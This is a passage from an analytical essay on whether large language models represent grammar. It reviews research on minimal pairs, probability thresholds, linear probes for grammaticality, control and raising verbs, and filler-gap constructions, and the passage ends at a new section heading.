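Their example uses the eight strings formed by choosing "the" or "a", then "moon" or "moons", then "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". Each is the correct wording of one message. The other five can occur only as errors, and an error is usually close to the correct wording, so "A moon emerge" is probably a failed attempt at "A moon emerges".

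Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose people want to say that the moon emerges 1,000 times for every time they want to say that several moons do. Suppose too that they slip once in a hundred times, and that the slip is equally likely to affect any of the three words. Each particular slip then happens about once in 300 times. Leaving out contributions too small to matter, the relative frequencies are:

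```
The moon emerges    1,000 × 0.99            = 990
The moon emerge     1,000 × 0.0033          = 3.3
The moons emerge    1 × 0.99                = about 1
```

The ungrammatical "The moon emerge" is more than three times as frequent as the grammatical "The moons emerge", because we have only one moon and talk about it a lot. GPT-2 also gives the ungrammatical string a higher probability. On this theory, that ranking doesn't show that GPT-2 is ignorant of agreement, since a model that perfectly matched the text in the example would rank the two strings in the same order.

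"The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge" are a better comparison. Both most likely express the same message, and the grammatical string is 300 times as frequent as the other. In general, for a well-matched pair of a grammatical string *s* and an ungrammatical string *s′*, the theory gives approximately:

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

where ε is the chance of a slip. A is a correction for how many different slips are possible and which other messages could have led to the same faulty string. When one subtracts the second line from the first, the probability of the message disappears and only the cost of the mistake remains. This is the justification for minimal pairs. In the moon example, the cost is about 8 bits. The four strings from Futrell's lecture differ by up to 44 bits, mostly for reasons unrelated to grammar, so it's not surprising that a threshold fails.

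### Three predictions and 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, including those in BLiMP. They used GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B for English, and a version of GPT-2 and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for Chinese.

They predicted, first, that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message. The models' log probabilities were strongly correlated. The correlation generally weakened as the sentences in a pair became less similar in meaning. The team estimated this similarity with a separate program that turns sentences into vectors.

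This confirms the prediction but provides little evidence about grammar, because two sentences that share nearly all their words would get similar probabilities even from a model based only on how common each word is.

The next prediction was that, if the message cancels out within a pair, the drop in a model's log probability should correspond to the drop in how acceptable people find the sentence. Hu and colleagues used existing ratings on a seven-point scale, for English sentences from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and Chinese ones from a syntax textbook. They removed badly matched pairs, such as one that paired a sentence about falling apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". The two drops were correlated in both languages. In English, the correlation weakened for less similar pairs, as predicted, but in Chinese there was no clear sign of this. This result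 is more informative than the first because word counts offer no obvious way to predict which mistakes bother people most.

Finally, they predicted that probability would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs were broken up. They measured separation by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. Despite the name, it has a simple meaning:

AUC = P(a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one)

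with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is what one would get by chance. Suppose there are only two pairs, with these surprisals:

| | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 20 bits | 30 bits |
| Pair 2 | 50 bits | 60 bits |

The model is right about both pairs, so its accuracy is 100 percent. But there are four ways to choose one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and in one of them the grammatical sentence has the higher surprisal (50 bits against 30). The AUC is therefore 0.75.

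The real results had the same pattern. The models were right on about 80 percent of English minimal pairs, but the AUC never exceeded 0.75. Hu and colleagues also tried four adjusted scores, of which two worked best. One is the average log probability per token. The other, the syntactic log-odds ratio, also subtracts the log frequency of each token, so that a sentence doesn't lose points for containing rare words:

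SLOR = (1/N) Σₙ [log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) − log P(wₙ)]

These scores improved the separation somewhat, but good and bad sentences still overlapped considerably.

Hu and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models which nearly always write grammatically score so poorly here, but their own theory suggests an explanation. If writers make a grammatical mistake one time in a hundred, at most one percent of the text is ungrammatical, and a model that samples from the same distribution will write just as well. The AUC, however, counts every test sentence equally, no matter how rarely anyone would write it. A test set full of improbable but correct sentences will therefore produce a low AUC even if the model nearly always writes grammatically.

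### Assumptions behind the argument

The theory explains why Leivada's threshold fails, but the threshold would also fail for a model with no grammar. The evidence that these models have learned some grammar comes mainly from their 80 percent accuracy and their agreement with people's ratings. Kodner and colleagues' worry about accidental cues in test sentences still applies to both results.

The argument from probabilities to grammar assumes, among other things, that each message has exactly one correct wording. Since "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" mean much the same, Hu and colleagues have to count the choice of wording as part of the message. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it makes messages hard to identify independently of their wording. If a grammatical sentence has a surprisingly low probability, one can always say that its message is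 rare.

They also assume that slips are uncommon and that their rate doesn't vary much from message to message. They acknowledge that this may be false for sentences with three levels of centre-embedding, where people probably make more mistakes. But such sentences are among those linguists most want to test.

The remaining assumptions concern how similar a string is to other strings. An ungrammatical string must not closely resemble the correct wording of a far more probable message, because that message would inflate its probability. Hu and colleagues count "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge", which differ by one letter, among the seven minimal pairs in their example. Their own definition requires the ungrammatical string in a pair to almost certainly express the same message as the grammatical one, but "The moon emerge" is much more likely to be about one moon than several. They missed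 this in a set of only eight strings, so some of the 67,000 pairs in BLiMP probably have the same problem. A model's errors on such pairs would make it look less competent than it is.

The theory describes text written by people, so it applies to a model only to the extent that the model's probabilities resemble those of such text. It shows that a system with a grammar would pass the pair test and fail the threshold test, but it doesn't rule out the same results from a system without one.

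### Cold water, water cold and cold laptops

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. Earlier studies had mostly compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, so only ungrammaticality could raise the surprisal. Leivada and colleagues compare this to serving people dishes whose only fault is too much salt, then concluding that a look of disgust is a sign of too much salt.

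Their experiment had 50 ordinary sentences, each with four altered versions. For "John was craving a glass of cold water", the endings were:

- "cold beer", which is less frequent but fine
- "water cold", which is ungrammatical
- "cold tears", which is grammatical but a strange thing to crave
- "cold laptops", which is grammatical but makes no sense as a drink

They reasoned that if surprisal reflects grammar, "water cold" should raise it the most. But in all eight models they tested, the nonsensical endings raised surprisal significantly more than the ungrammatical ones. Seven of the models showed no significant difference between the ungrammatical and the merely strange endings, and in the eighth the strange endings raised it more.

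This is good evidence that nobody can diagnose a sentence as ungrammatical from a jump in surprisal. But with minimal pairs, the experimenter already knows which sentence is ungrammatical and wants to find out whether the model's probabilities reflect it. To use Leivada and colleagues' comparison, an experimenter who secretly adds salt to one of two otherwise identical dishes can learn from a diner's face whether they taste it.

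Hu and colleagues' theory also gives no reason to expect "water cold" to be the most surprising ending. It probably expresses the same message as "cold water", with one grammatical error. "Cold laptops" expresses a message that hardly anyone has ever wanted to convey, and the theory sets no limit on how improbable a message can be. Leivada and colleagues' results fit the theory rather well.

They have a stronger point about the lower probability of "water cold". The phrase poorly matches the forms in the training text, as does "cold laptops", and both may get low probabilities simply because they are unfamiliar. If so, the model doesn't distinguish phrases that break a rule from phrases that nobody happens to say, which was Katzir's complaint too. The probability alone can't settle this, but the activations that produce it might contain separate information about grammaticality.

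### Looking for grammaticality in the activations

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for such a trace with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. They took 50,000 sentences from a linguistic corpus and a collection of books, and damaged a copy of each by inserting random tokens, deleting tokens or shuffling a few neighbouring ones. They trained the probe to tell originals from damaged copies using the activations at the last token. They then evaluated it on sentences that people had written or labelled to test grammar, which contain much subtler faults.

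In six base models with one to nine billion parameters, the probe separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than probability did. Probability did better on pairs that differed only in plausibility, as one would expect if the probe had found something closer to grammar. The probe's scores were also only loosely correlated with probability (0.09 to 0.47).

A probe trained only on English also worked to some extent in other languages. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the probe's AUC was 0.83 on Swedish, compared with 0.66 for probability, and 0.67 on Chinese, compared with 0.58. The exception was a set of Dutch minimal pairs, on which probability did better in all four models tested.

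Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for a set of grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and subtracted:

θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

The result, θ, is a direction in the space of activations. They classified a new sentence with activations *x* as grammatical if θ · x was above zero. Suppose a model had only two activations, with averages of (1, 0) for good sentences and (−1, 0) for bad ones. Then θ is (2, 0), and a new sentence at (0.5, 4) scores 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 4 = 1, so it counts as grammatical. The second activation may record something else about the sentence, such as its topic, but it doesn't affect the score.

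A more powerful probe could learn complicated rules of its own from the labelled examples, so its success might reflect what the probe learned more than what the model knows. A probe based on the difference between two averages can learn very little in this way, but it is less accurate. Li and Kim also used only the model's last layer, though Wang and colleagues had found that middle layers generally work best.

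They used a lenient measure of success, counting a probe as successful on a test set if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels and the gap was at least five percentage points. When they trained on examples from the linguistics literature and tested on BLiMP, probes for the smallest model succeeded on 9 of the 67 sets, and those for Qwen3-14B succeeded on 63. Probes for every other model succeeded on at least 27.

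### Ruling out probability and plausibility

Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable than ungrammatical ones, so a probe that seems to detect grammaticality might only be detecting probability. Li and Kim tested this by training probes on grammatical examples from the least probable fifth of the available sentences and ungrammatical examples from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would then misclassify most new sentences. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model, and in some it rose.

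To test whether the probes relied on plausibility, they trained them on plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones, whose verbs have unsuitable subjects or objects. A probe that detected anything strange would classify all of these as ungrammatical, including the grammatical ones. Accuracy fell by only 1.1 points on average and 4.3 at most.

The separation wasn't complete. Grammar probes succeeded on 11.2 percent of tests about other properties, such as whether an event is possible or a statement true. For comparison, grammar probes succeeded on 55.9 percent of tests when Li and Kim trained them on one BLiMP set and tested them on others or on new sentences from the same set. To see whether this overlap mattered, they computed a direction φ for the other properties in the same way as θ, and removed the part of θ that pointed along it:

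θ′ = θ − (θ · φ / φ · φ) φ

The new direction detected grammaticality about as well as the old one, except in some of the smaller models. In a check, removing an average of other grammar directions instead made the probes fail. So most of what the probes detected seems to be grammaticality itself, mixed with a little general acceptability.

### One direction for many constructions and languages

If a model handled each grammatical phenomenon with a separate trick, a probe trained on subject–verb agreement shouldn't work for the placement of "ever". Li and Kim trained probes on each of 40 BLiMP sets and tested them on all 40. At the end of the sentence, probes succeeded in 94 percent of the combinations for Llama-3.1-8B and 8 percent for the smallest model. Excluding tests where both sets concerned the same phenomenon lowered the success rate by only about two points on average, though probes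 were 6.6 points more accurate within a phenomenon than across phenomena.

The probes also detected the violation at the right place. In "These dogs likes to jump", nothing is wrong until "likes". Probes that used the activations just before such a word detected nothing, while those that used the activations at the word itself often detected the violation.

Transfer between languages depended heavily on the model. Li and Kim took the five models with the strongest results and tested probes trained on English on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. In the two Llama models, these probes did nearly as well as probes trained on the language being tested. In OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, the success rate fell sharply, though some probes still worked. Llama's developers deliberately trained it on several languages, which may be why the direction found in Llama is more general.

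The probes also failed on some English constructions in every model, and Li and Kim don't know why. On minimal pairs, the probes ranged from 13.4 points worse than probability to 6.9 points better, with better results in larger models. Successful probes had modest accuracy, averaging 66.6 percent on English in the five strongest models, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Likelihood and correctness

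The probe judges each sentence on its own against a fixed threshold of zero, as Leivada and her co-authors asked for in 2024. However, it misjudges a third of the sentences, and a speaker who did that would hardly count as competent in English. Because the probe is so simple, its accuracy probably underestimates what is in the activations, but nobody has yet found a threshold that comes close to judging sentences as well as Leivada and her co-authors think speakers can.

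The activations of larger language models contain information about grammaticality that the probability of the sentence doesn't account for, and much of it is common to constructions as different as agreement and questions. Katzir's claim about language models that "any attempt they might make to judge goodness is based on likelihood" therefore now looks wrong for the larger ones. According to Hu and colleagues, Katzir and a co-author have also conceded that probability is sometimes close enough to grammaticality to be informative.

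He could still reply that information isn't the same as a standard of correctness. The researchers supplied the labels, and the probe found a direction that matched them. Neither team altered the activations along this direction to see whether the model's output changed, so the models may make little use of it. No one knows why training produces it, either. Perhaps it helps a model to track how carefully someone has written, because texts with one mistake tend to contain more. Li and Kim mention a similar explanation for why models represent truth, and say that researchers could check the training data for such a pattern in grammar.

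Even if that is the explanation, the model would still distinguish well-formed from badly formed text independently of how common a particular sentence is. That is a good part of what Katzir said was missing. A speaker who writes "the key to the cabinets are", notices the mistake and changes the verb is doing something more. An experimenter could test a model for a similar ability by checking whether the direction responds to the model's own errors and whether strengthening it leads the model to correct them.

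## Do language models represent relations that word order does not show?

"John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave" differ only in the verb, but Mary is the one to leave in the first sentence and John in the second. Neither sentence states the subject of "leave", so the listener has to infer it. Linguists use the term "control" for the relation between the missing subject and the noun that supplies it. "Tell" is an object-control verb because its object supplies the missing subject, and "promise" is a subject-control verb because its subject does.

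The 1965 theory writes the missing subject into the deep structure, and a transformation then deletes it:

```
John told Mary [Mary leave]
John promised Mary [John leave]
```

Other theories use a silent pronoun, or put the information in the dictionary entries for "tell" and "promise". The person who leaves is the same in every theory, so control is a good test of deep structure in the looser sense of relations that word order doesn't show.

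### Shortcuts for finding out who leaves

A learner could get most of these sentences right without understanding control, by choosing the noun nearest to the infinitive. That gives "Mary" in both examples, which is right for "told" and wrong for "promised". The shortcut would rarely fail. *The Curious Case of Control* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2022) searched a million sentences of web text and found 10,435 with object control but only 209 with subject control.

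The linguist Carol Chomsky found in 1969 that children between five and ten regularly misunderstood "promise" sentences in this way. They may have been choosing the person who was told or promised something, rather than the nearest noun. In 1974 Michael Maratsos gave children passives such as "Joe was told by Cole to call", where Cole is nearer but Joe has to call, and they correctly chose Joe. A child who always chooses the person who was told or promised something would get both "told" sentences right and the "promised" sentence wrong.

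Language models have used other shortcuts. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme asked several models questions such as "Who came, Casey or Avery?" Some, including every size of GPT-Neo, did better on "promise" than on "tell", as if they were choosing the first noun. T5-type models behaved more like Maratsos's children. GPT-3 did well on both active constructions but worse on the passive. These models are long out of date, but their results show that models don't always do better on the construction that is more frequent in their training text.

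Raising is a different relation that looks the same. "John seems to leave" has the same form as "John wants to leave", but John does some wanting and no seeming. English has "There seems to be a problem" and not "There wants to be a problem", because "seem" asks nothing of its subject. In a transformational account, "John" starts out as the subject of "leave" and rises into the main clause, which gives the construction its name:

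```
John wants [John leave]
seems [John leave]
```

### What activations can show

Given "John promised Mary to leave," a model may wrongly answer that Mary leaves. The model may not have represented who leaves, or it may have represented this correctly but not used it in its answer. Researchers examine the model's activations to distinguish these cases.

Like the probes for grammaticality, a probe for the grammatical links between words can find information that the model doesn't use. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) measured how well probes could recover these links in 32 models. The probes' success had no clear relation to how often the models preferred the grammatical sentences in BLiMP.

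Another method uses the model's own output step, a matrix W that turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token. One can apply the same matrix to an earlier layer:

score of token c at layer l = (W hₗ)_c

where hₗ stands for the activations at layer l. If "John" already outscores "Mary" halfway through the network, the information is in a form that the output step can read. No one has trained a classifier here, so a clever classifier can't be the reason for success. But the training of the model only fitted W to the last layer, so a poor score earlier on may just mean that the information is there in another form.

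To show that the model uses the information, experimenters have to intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. They can copy activations from one sentence into another (patching), add a direction to them (steering) or erase something from them. *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* reports that erasing the information needed to assign words to detailed grammatical categories made a network much worse at predicting words. So the network was using that information, or something else that the erasure removed with it.

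### Forty-eight sentences about control

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, applied all of these methods except erasure to the same 48 sentences. The sentences were split equally among English, Chinese and German, and half of those in each language had subject control. The seven main models were open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4 families, with at most 14 billion parameters. The team tested the models' answers by comparing the probabilities of two continuations. In the question format, these were the two names, following "Who is understood to leave early?" In the paraphrase format, they were whole sentences, such as "John is understood to leave early" and "Mary is understood to leave early."

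The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the Qwen3 models, with the best probe's accuracy on subject control. Guessing would give 50.

| Model | Format | Object control | Subject control | Probe, subject control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, base | question | 38 | 71 | 93 |
| 0.6 billion, base | paraphrase | 75 | 54 | 93 |
| 0.6 billion, instruct | question | 58 | 25 | 90 |
| 0.6 billion, instruct | paraphrase | 71 | 50 | 90 |
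| 14 billion, instruct | question | 83 | 79 | 100 |
| 14 billion, instruct | paraphrase | 96 | 58 | 100 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode who leaves but often fail to use it, because a preference for the nearest noun overrides it at the output. Their clearest case is the small instruct model, which answered 25 percent of the items correctly, while a probe reached 90 percent accuracy. The model's own output matrix, applied at the best layer, scored 67 percent on the same items. On paraphrases, the 14-billion-parameter model answered 58 percent correctly, and the probe scored 100 percent.

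There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. The test had only 24 subject-control sentences, so 25 percent is six right answers and 58 percent is fourteen. The probe's figure is also the best of many. For the largest model, the team tried five choices of which words' activations to use at each of 40 layers, which makes 200 probes. If all 200 guessed independently, the best would typically get about 33 of the 48 sentences right, or 69 percent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the best score expected from guessing is lower than that, but the best probes for three of the seven models scored only 60 to 67 percent overall and may have done no better than guessing.

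The Qwen3 probes did far better than that, so they detected some information, but not necessarily who leaves. In these sentences the verb settles the answer, since the object always leaves after a verb like "tell" and the subject always leaves after one like "promise". A probe could therefore succeed by recognizing individual verbs. Lu and colleagues tested this by leaving a verb out of the probe's training sentences and then testing the probe on it. For the small instruct model, accuracy on subject control fell from 90 percent to 47. In the other five models below 14 billion parameters it fell to between 8 and 50 percent, presumably because the probe often classified unfamiliar verbs with those like "tell". The most striking gap in the study, between the probe's accuracy and the model's answers, is therefore mostly due to the probe recognizing individual verbs.

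The 14-billion-parameter model passed this test, with a drop from 99 percent to 97. This is impressive because all the German subject-control sentences used the same verb, *versprach* ("promised"), so when the team left it out, the probe had to classify them from what it had learned about subject control in English and Chinese. The model evidently represents something that verbs of promising share across languages. But the probe only had to sort sentences into two types, not identify who was to leave. Passives would test whether it can do the second, because in "John was told by Mary to leave" the verb is of the "tell" type but the first noun names the person who is to leave. If a probe trained on active sentences could also handle passives, that would be much better evidence that the model represents who is to leave.

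The gap in the largest model's answers isn't very robust. The team ran two other versions of the test, which averaged over both orders of the options, and the model got 94 and 96 percent of the subject-control sentences right, compared with 58 percent before. The order itself made a difference of only about four points, so the wording or scoring of the question probably mattered more. A third scoring method gave 50 percent. The 58 percent therefore reflects how the question was asked at least as much as how the model handles control.

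The table doesn't fit the nearest-noun explanation very well. In the question format, the small base model did much better on "promise" than on "tell", and the largest model did about equally well on both.

Interventions gave mixed results. Lu and colleagues added the probe's direction to the small instruct model's activations at various strengths, but this corrected none of the wrong subject-control answers they tried it on. Patching worked to some extent. Copying in activations from sentences the model had answered correctly fixed up to 37 percentage points more of its wrong subject-control answers than copying from sentences it had answered incorrectly. In the largest model, the difference was at most 19 points. In both models, patching worked best about ten layers after the layer where the probe performed best, while in the two base models the layers roughly coincided. However, patching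 replaces all the activations at the two nouns and the lower verb, so it transfers much more than information about control. On object control, patches from correctly answered sentences sometimes did worse than patches from incorrectly answered ones.

### Wanting and seeming

Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, asked whether models distinguish control from raising. She used a probe that John Hewitt and Christopher Manning had designed in 2019 to recover dependency trees, which link words directly to each other. The probe learns a matrix B such that, for any two words i and j with activations hᵢ and hⱼ,

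number of links between i and j ≈ |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|²

"They wanted to annoy him" and "They seemed to annoy him" have the same dependency tree, so a probe that tracked only that tree would give the same distances between words in both sentences. In generative syntax their trees differ, because "want" takes a larger clause than "seem", with an extra layer between the main verb and "to". If the model's activations reflect that layer, the probe's distances between words on either side of it should be larger with "want" than with "seem".

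Kennedy made 33,120 sentences from six verbs of each type and tested eight models, the newest from the Qwen2.5 family. These are the average distances:

| Words | Links in the tree | Control ("wanted") | Raising ("seemed") |
|---|---|---|---|
| they, annoy | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| they, him | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| they, to | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| annoy, him | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

As the theory predicts, the distances across the clause boundary are longer for control, and the distance within the lower clause is the same in both constructions. The activations therefore differ between the constructions in a way that the dependency tree does not show.

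The extra layer may not explain that difference. The layer lies above "to", so it should lengthen the distance to "to" as much as the others, but only two of the eight models showed a significant difference there. Kennedy finds this puzzling and suggests that "to" has too little meaning for its activations to record much structure. She also allows that the whole effect could come from meaning, since the subject of "want" has a role that the subject of "seem" lacks. That explanation fits the long and short distances equally well, and a linguist who doesn't believe in the extra layer can accept it. The tens of thousands of sentences do little to decide between the two explanations, because they contain only twelve main verbs. Other constructions would help more. In preliminary work, Kennedy found that the distance between "what" and "eat" grows from "What did she see him eat" to "What did she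 think he ate", where the lower clause is larger.

### Passives and other transformations

The passive was the standard example of a transformation, and Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, trained models to turn active sentences into passives. In every training example, moving the object to the front gave the same result as moving the second noun phrase. The two rules give different results for a sentence like "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail", where the object is "her quail" but the second noun phrase is "my unicorns". T5 and BART, which had already been trained on large amounts of ordinary English, moved the object in essentially every case. A transformer trained only on this task's examples did so 4 percent of the time, and otherwise it nearly always moved the second noun phrase.

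So T5 and BART had learned enough about grouping from ordinary text to apply the passive rule correctly, and the same was largely true of questions. They may not have learned to understand a passive by reconstructing the active, which one might expect a system with 1965-style transformations to do.

Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information in Large Language Models*, looked for the transformations inside a model. They had another language model write pairs of sentences, such as "It seems that John is honest" and "John seems to be honest", for ten kinds of transformation. They then averaged the activations over all the words of each sentence in Pythia-410M, a small open model, and subtracted:

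Δ = h(transformed sentence) − h(original sentence)

The differences formed a separate cluster for each transformation, with related transformations near each other. A model that represented only which words were present would also produce clusters, because every passive adds a form of "be" and usually "by", and every sentence pair for "seem" drops "it" and "that". The clusters therefore don't establish that the model contains something like a passive rule. A fairer comparison would include pairs with the same vocabulary changes but no grammatical relation between the sentences.

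The choice of pairs is also a little odd. Both members of each pair are finished sentences, whereas a deep structure isn't something anyone says. One transformation turns "The book on the table disappeared" into "The book disappeared on the table", which means something else, although transformations in the 1965 theory had to preserve meaning.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to perform named transformations, alone and in combination, then tested it on combinations it hadn't seen. For example, after learning to apply A after B and B after C, it had to apply A after C. It often produced most of the right words but seldom exactly the right sentence, unless the researchers gave it the intermediate step. A speaker who had mastered the separate rules should be able to combine them freely. But the team had only a few hundred examples of each combination, so the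 failure may be due more to fine-tuning on small datasets than to gaps in what the model had already learned.

### Missing objects

"I know who the man liked" is a complete sentence, but "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". In the first sentence, the object "who" comes earlier, and the listener has to connect it with the empty place after "liked". Linguists call the displaced phrase a filler and the empty place a gap. English has many constructions of this kind, including questions, relative clauses and clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked".

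Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether models handle seven such constructions by a common mechanism. They looked for a single direction **a** in a model's activations that controls whether it expects a gap. Let **b** be the activations for a sentence without a filler, and **s** those for a matching sentence with one. The intervention replaces only the part of **b** that lies along **a**:

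**b**′ = **b** + (**s** · **a** − **b** · **a**) **a**

For example, if **a** = (1, 0), **b** = (1, 3) and **s** = (4, 2), then **b**′ = (4, 3). The part along **a** comes from the sentence with the filler, and the rest of **b** is unchanged. Training adjusts **a** until this swap makes the model predict a full stop where it would have predicted "him".

Finding a direction that works for one construction isn't very informative, because enough training may well produce one. A stronger test was whether a direction trained on some constructions would work on another, and it did in models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. For example, a direction learned from questions could make a model predict a gap in a cleft. The same directions had much less effect on subject-verb agreement. They also had little effect on a control task that involved the same choice between a full stop and "him"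 but no filler, so they weren't just making the model end the sentence.

This is the strongest evidence here that a model uses an abstract feature of grammar, because when the experimenters changed the feature, the model's predictions changed too. The mechanism is less tidy than most theories would suggest. The intervention worked better when both sentences were about people, or both about things, although the difference between "who" and "what" isn't supposed to affect the structure. Directions learned from common constructions tended to transfer to rarer ones that resembled them, as a usage-based linguist might expect, but those learned from relative clauses, the most common of all, transferred to little else. When another clause came between the filler and the gap, a direction learned from simple sentences worked at first, largely failed in the middle of the sentence and recovered towards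 the end. Boguraev and colleagues point out that the corresponding categories may be just as fuzzy in people.

The intervention changes whether the model expects an object, not which noun it treats as the object. Understanding "It was the boy that the man liked" requires knowing that the man liked the boy, but a model could register that an object is missing without identifying the boy as that object. An experimenter could go further by swapping the filler itself, then asking the model who liked whom.

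Tests of language models give less support to a more specific prediction of generative theory. On many accounts, a question word that moves out of a lower clause first stops at the edge of that clause. People process some long-distance questions more easily when the sentence has such a stopping place than when it has a noun phrase instead. *Successive-cyclic movement in humans and neural language models* reports that three GPT-style models didn't reproduce this advantage. These models may well handle fillers and gaps without intermediate stops, though larger models might behave differently.

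### Guessing which words to delete

Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation in both Humans and Large Language Models*, tested for hierarchical structure without looking at activations. They told people and models that John has a special way of speaking and would say "she had" for "She had an idea", then asked what he would say for "We put some orders together". They didn't mention phrases, and the example fits many rules, such as deleting the last two words. A participant who answers "We put together" has deleted a phrase, "some orders", while one who answers "We put some" has deleted "orders together", which is not a phrase.

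English speakers, Chinese speakers and a 2023 version of ChatGPT all deleted whole phrases much more often than chance. On a set of sentences with the same structure and word order in both languages, people deleted a phrase in 93 percent of cases in English and 97 percent in Chinese. ChatGPT did so in 87 percent of cases in English but only 43 percent in Chinese, which was still above chance. When given an example that removed a noun phrase directly after a verb, and then a sentence with "for the future" after the verb, both people and ChatGPT tended to delete "for the future" in English. In Chinese, both leaned towards deleting only the equivalent of "the future".

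By pairing one sentence with many different examples, the team could even reconstruct a tree. They illustrate the method with 1,000 answers for "John found the cat":

| Deleted words | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| the cat | 530 |
| found the cat | 440 |
| John found | 30 |

The tree [John [found [the cat]]] contains the first two strings as phrases and so accounts for 97 percent of the answers, while the tree [[John found] [the cat]] accounts for 56 percent. In the actual experiment, the best trees accounted for about 80 percent of the deletions by people and by ChatGPT, and they resembled the trees that linguists had drawn for the same sentences significantly more than random trees did. We need this kind of additional evidence to choose between grammars that produce the same sentences but group the words differently.

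A commenter on the Language Log post *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025) objected that phrases are also chunks of meaning, and that their words often occur together, so a model could delete the most cohesive chunk without representing a tree. The supplement to the published version, *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation in humans and large language models* (2025), gives this some support. It reports that people and ChatGPT were both less likely to separate a verb from its preposition when the two commonly go together, as in "look at". But ChatGPT also deleted whole phrases from sentences whose words don't make sense together, such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval". And a small network given only the words and their positions needed a hundred or more training examples to match what ChatGPT did after one. I therefore take these results as good evidence that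 ChatGPT groups words into phrases, but weaker evidence that it represents a complete tree.

The task needs only a model's answers, so it works even on models whose parameters are secret. Liu and colleagues got broadly similar results from GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3, all of which have since been replaced by newer models. Futrell and Mahowald give an anecdote about a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6. Some critics had asked models to pretend that "glart" means both a kind of alien and the action of pleasing, and to say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Claude gave the answer the critics had in mind, and warned that the roles might be reversed if the subject of "glart" were the one being pleased, which is the distinction between "easy to please" and "eager to please". Futrell and Mahowald don't recommend testing models with single prompts, and this one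 asks for an explicit judgment about grammar, which may draw on different abilities from ordinary reading.

### Would this be deep structure?

None of these experiments could show that a model has a deep structure in the 1965 sense, with a complete tree underlying each sentence. A language model processes text from left to right and starts predicting before the sentence is complete, so it isn't obvious where such a tree would fit in. The direction that Boguraev and colleagues found is equally compatible with a moved phrase, a gap listed in a dictionary entry or a learned pattern with an empty slot.

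The experiments can show that a model is sensitive to the relations that deep structure was meant to explain. The evidence is good for gaps, where it includes successful interventions, but weaker for control and raising. Larger models seem to distinguish the types of verb, but probing experiments haven't yet shown that a model links John to the leaving.

A model could also represent these relations very differently from the way people do. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations of sentence meaning in the human brain* compared model activations with brain scans of people reading sentences. It concludes that transformers clearly encode who does what to whom, but that the sentences they represent similarly are not the ones the brain represents similarly. This is stronger evidence against models as theories of the brain than against their linguistic competence.

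### Is the gap one between competence and performance?

A probe can find more in a model's activations than its answers show. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Linyang He and others that calls the activations the model's competence and the answers its performance. Lu and colleagues are more careful, and warn that a high probe score isn't a measure of syntactic competence in any full sense.

The caution seems right, because competence is supposed to explain what a speaker can say and understand, and information that has no effect on a model's output can't help explain that output. A good enough classifier could extract who did what to whom from a recording of a Finnish conversation, but that wouldn't show that the recording has any competence in Finnish.

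We have better reasons than that for crediting people with knowledge they fail to use. For example, people often correct their agreement errors when they reread, and a nearby plural noun is a plausible cause of the slip. To make the same case for a model, we would want evidence that it gets the sentences right under better conditions, that the same internal state produces its right answers in each condition, and that something identifiable interferes when it fails.

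The small instruct model in the control study doesn't meet even the first of these requirements. When the team balanced the order of the options, it got between 50 and 65 percent of the subject-control sentences right, and the probe's success depended on having seen the verbs. The 14-billion-parameter model is a much better candidate. On the same sentences, it got 58 percent right in the paraphrase format and around 95 percent in two others, so its failures can't simply be due to not knowing what "promise" means. But this evidence comes from the model's answers, and it also makes the gap between those answers and the probe look small.

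Nobody has yet shown why the model fails in the paraphrase format. An experimenter could look for activations that lead to the right answer in the easier versions, then check whether they are also present, but outweighed by others, when the model fails. If they are, Katzir's claim that nothing in a language model corresponds to the gap between knowledge and use would be false for at least this model.

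## Does failing to explain or diagram a sentence show a lack of competence?

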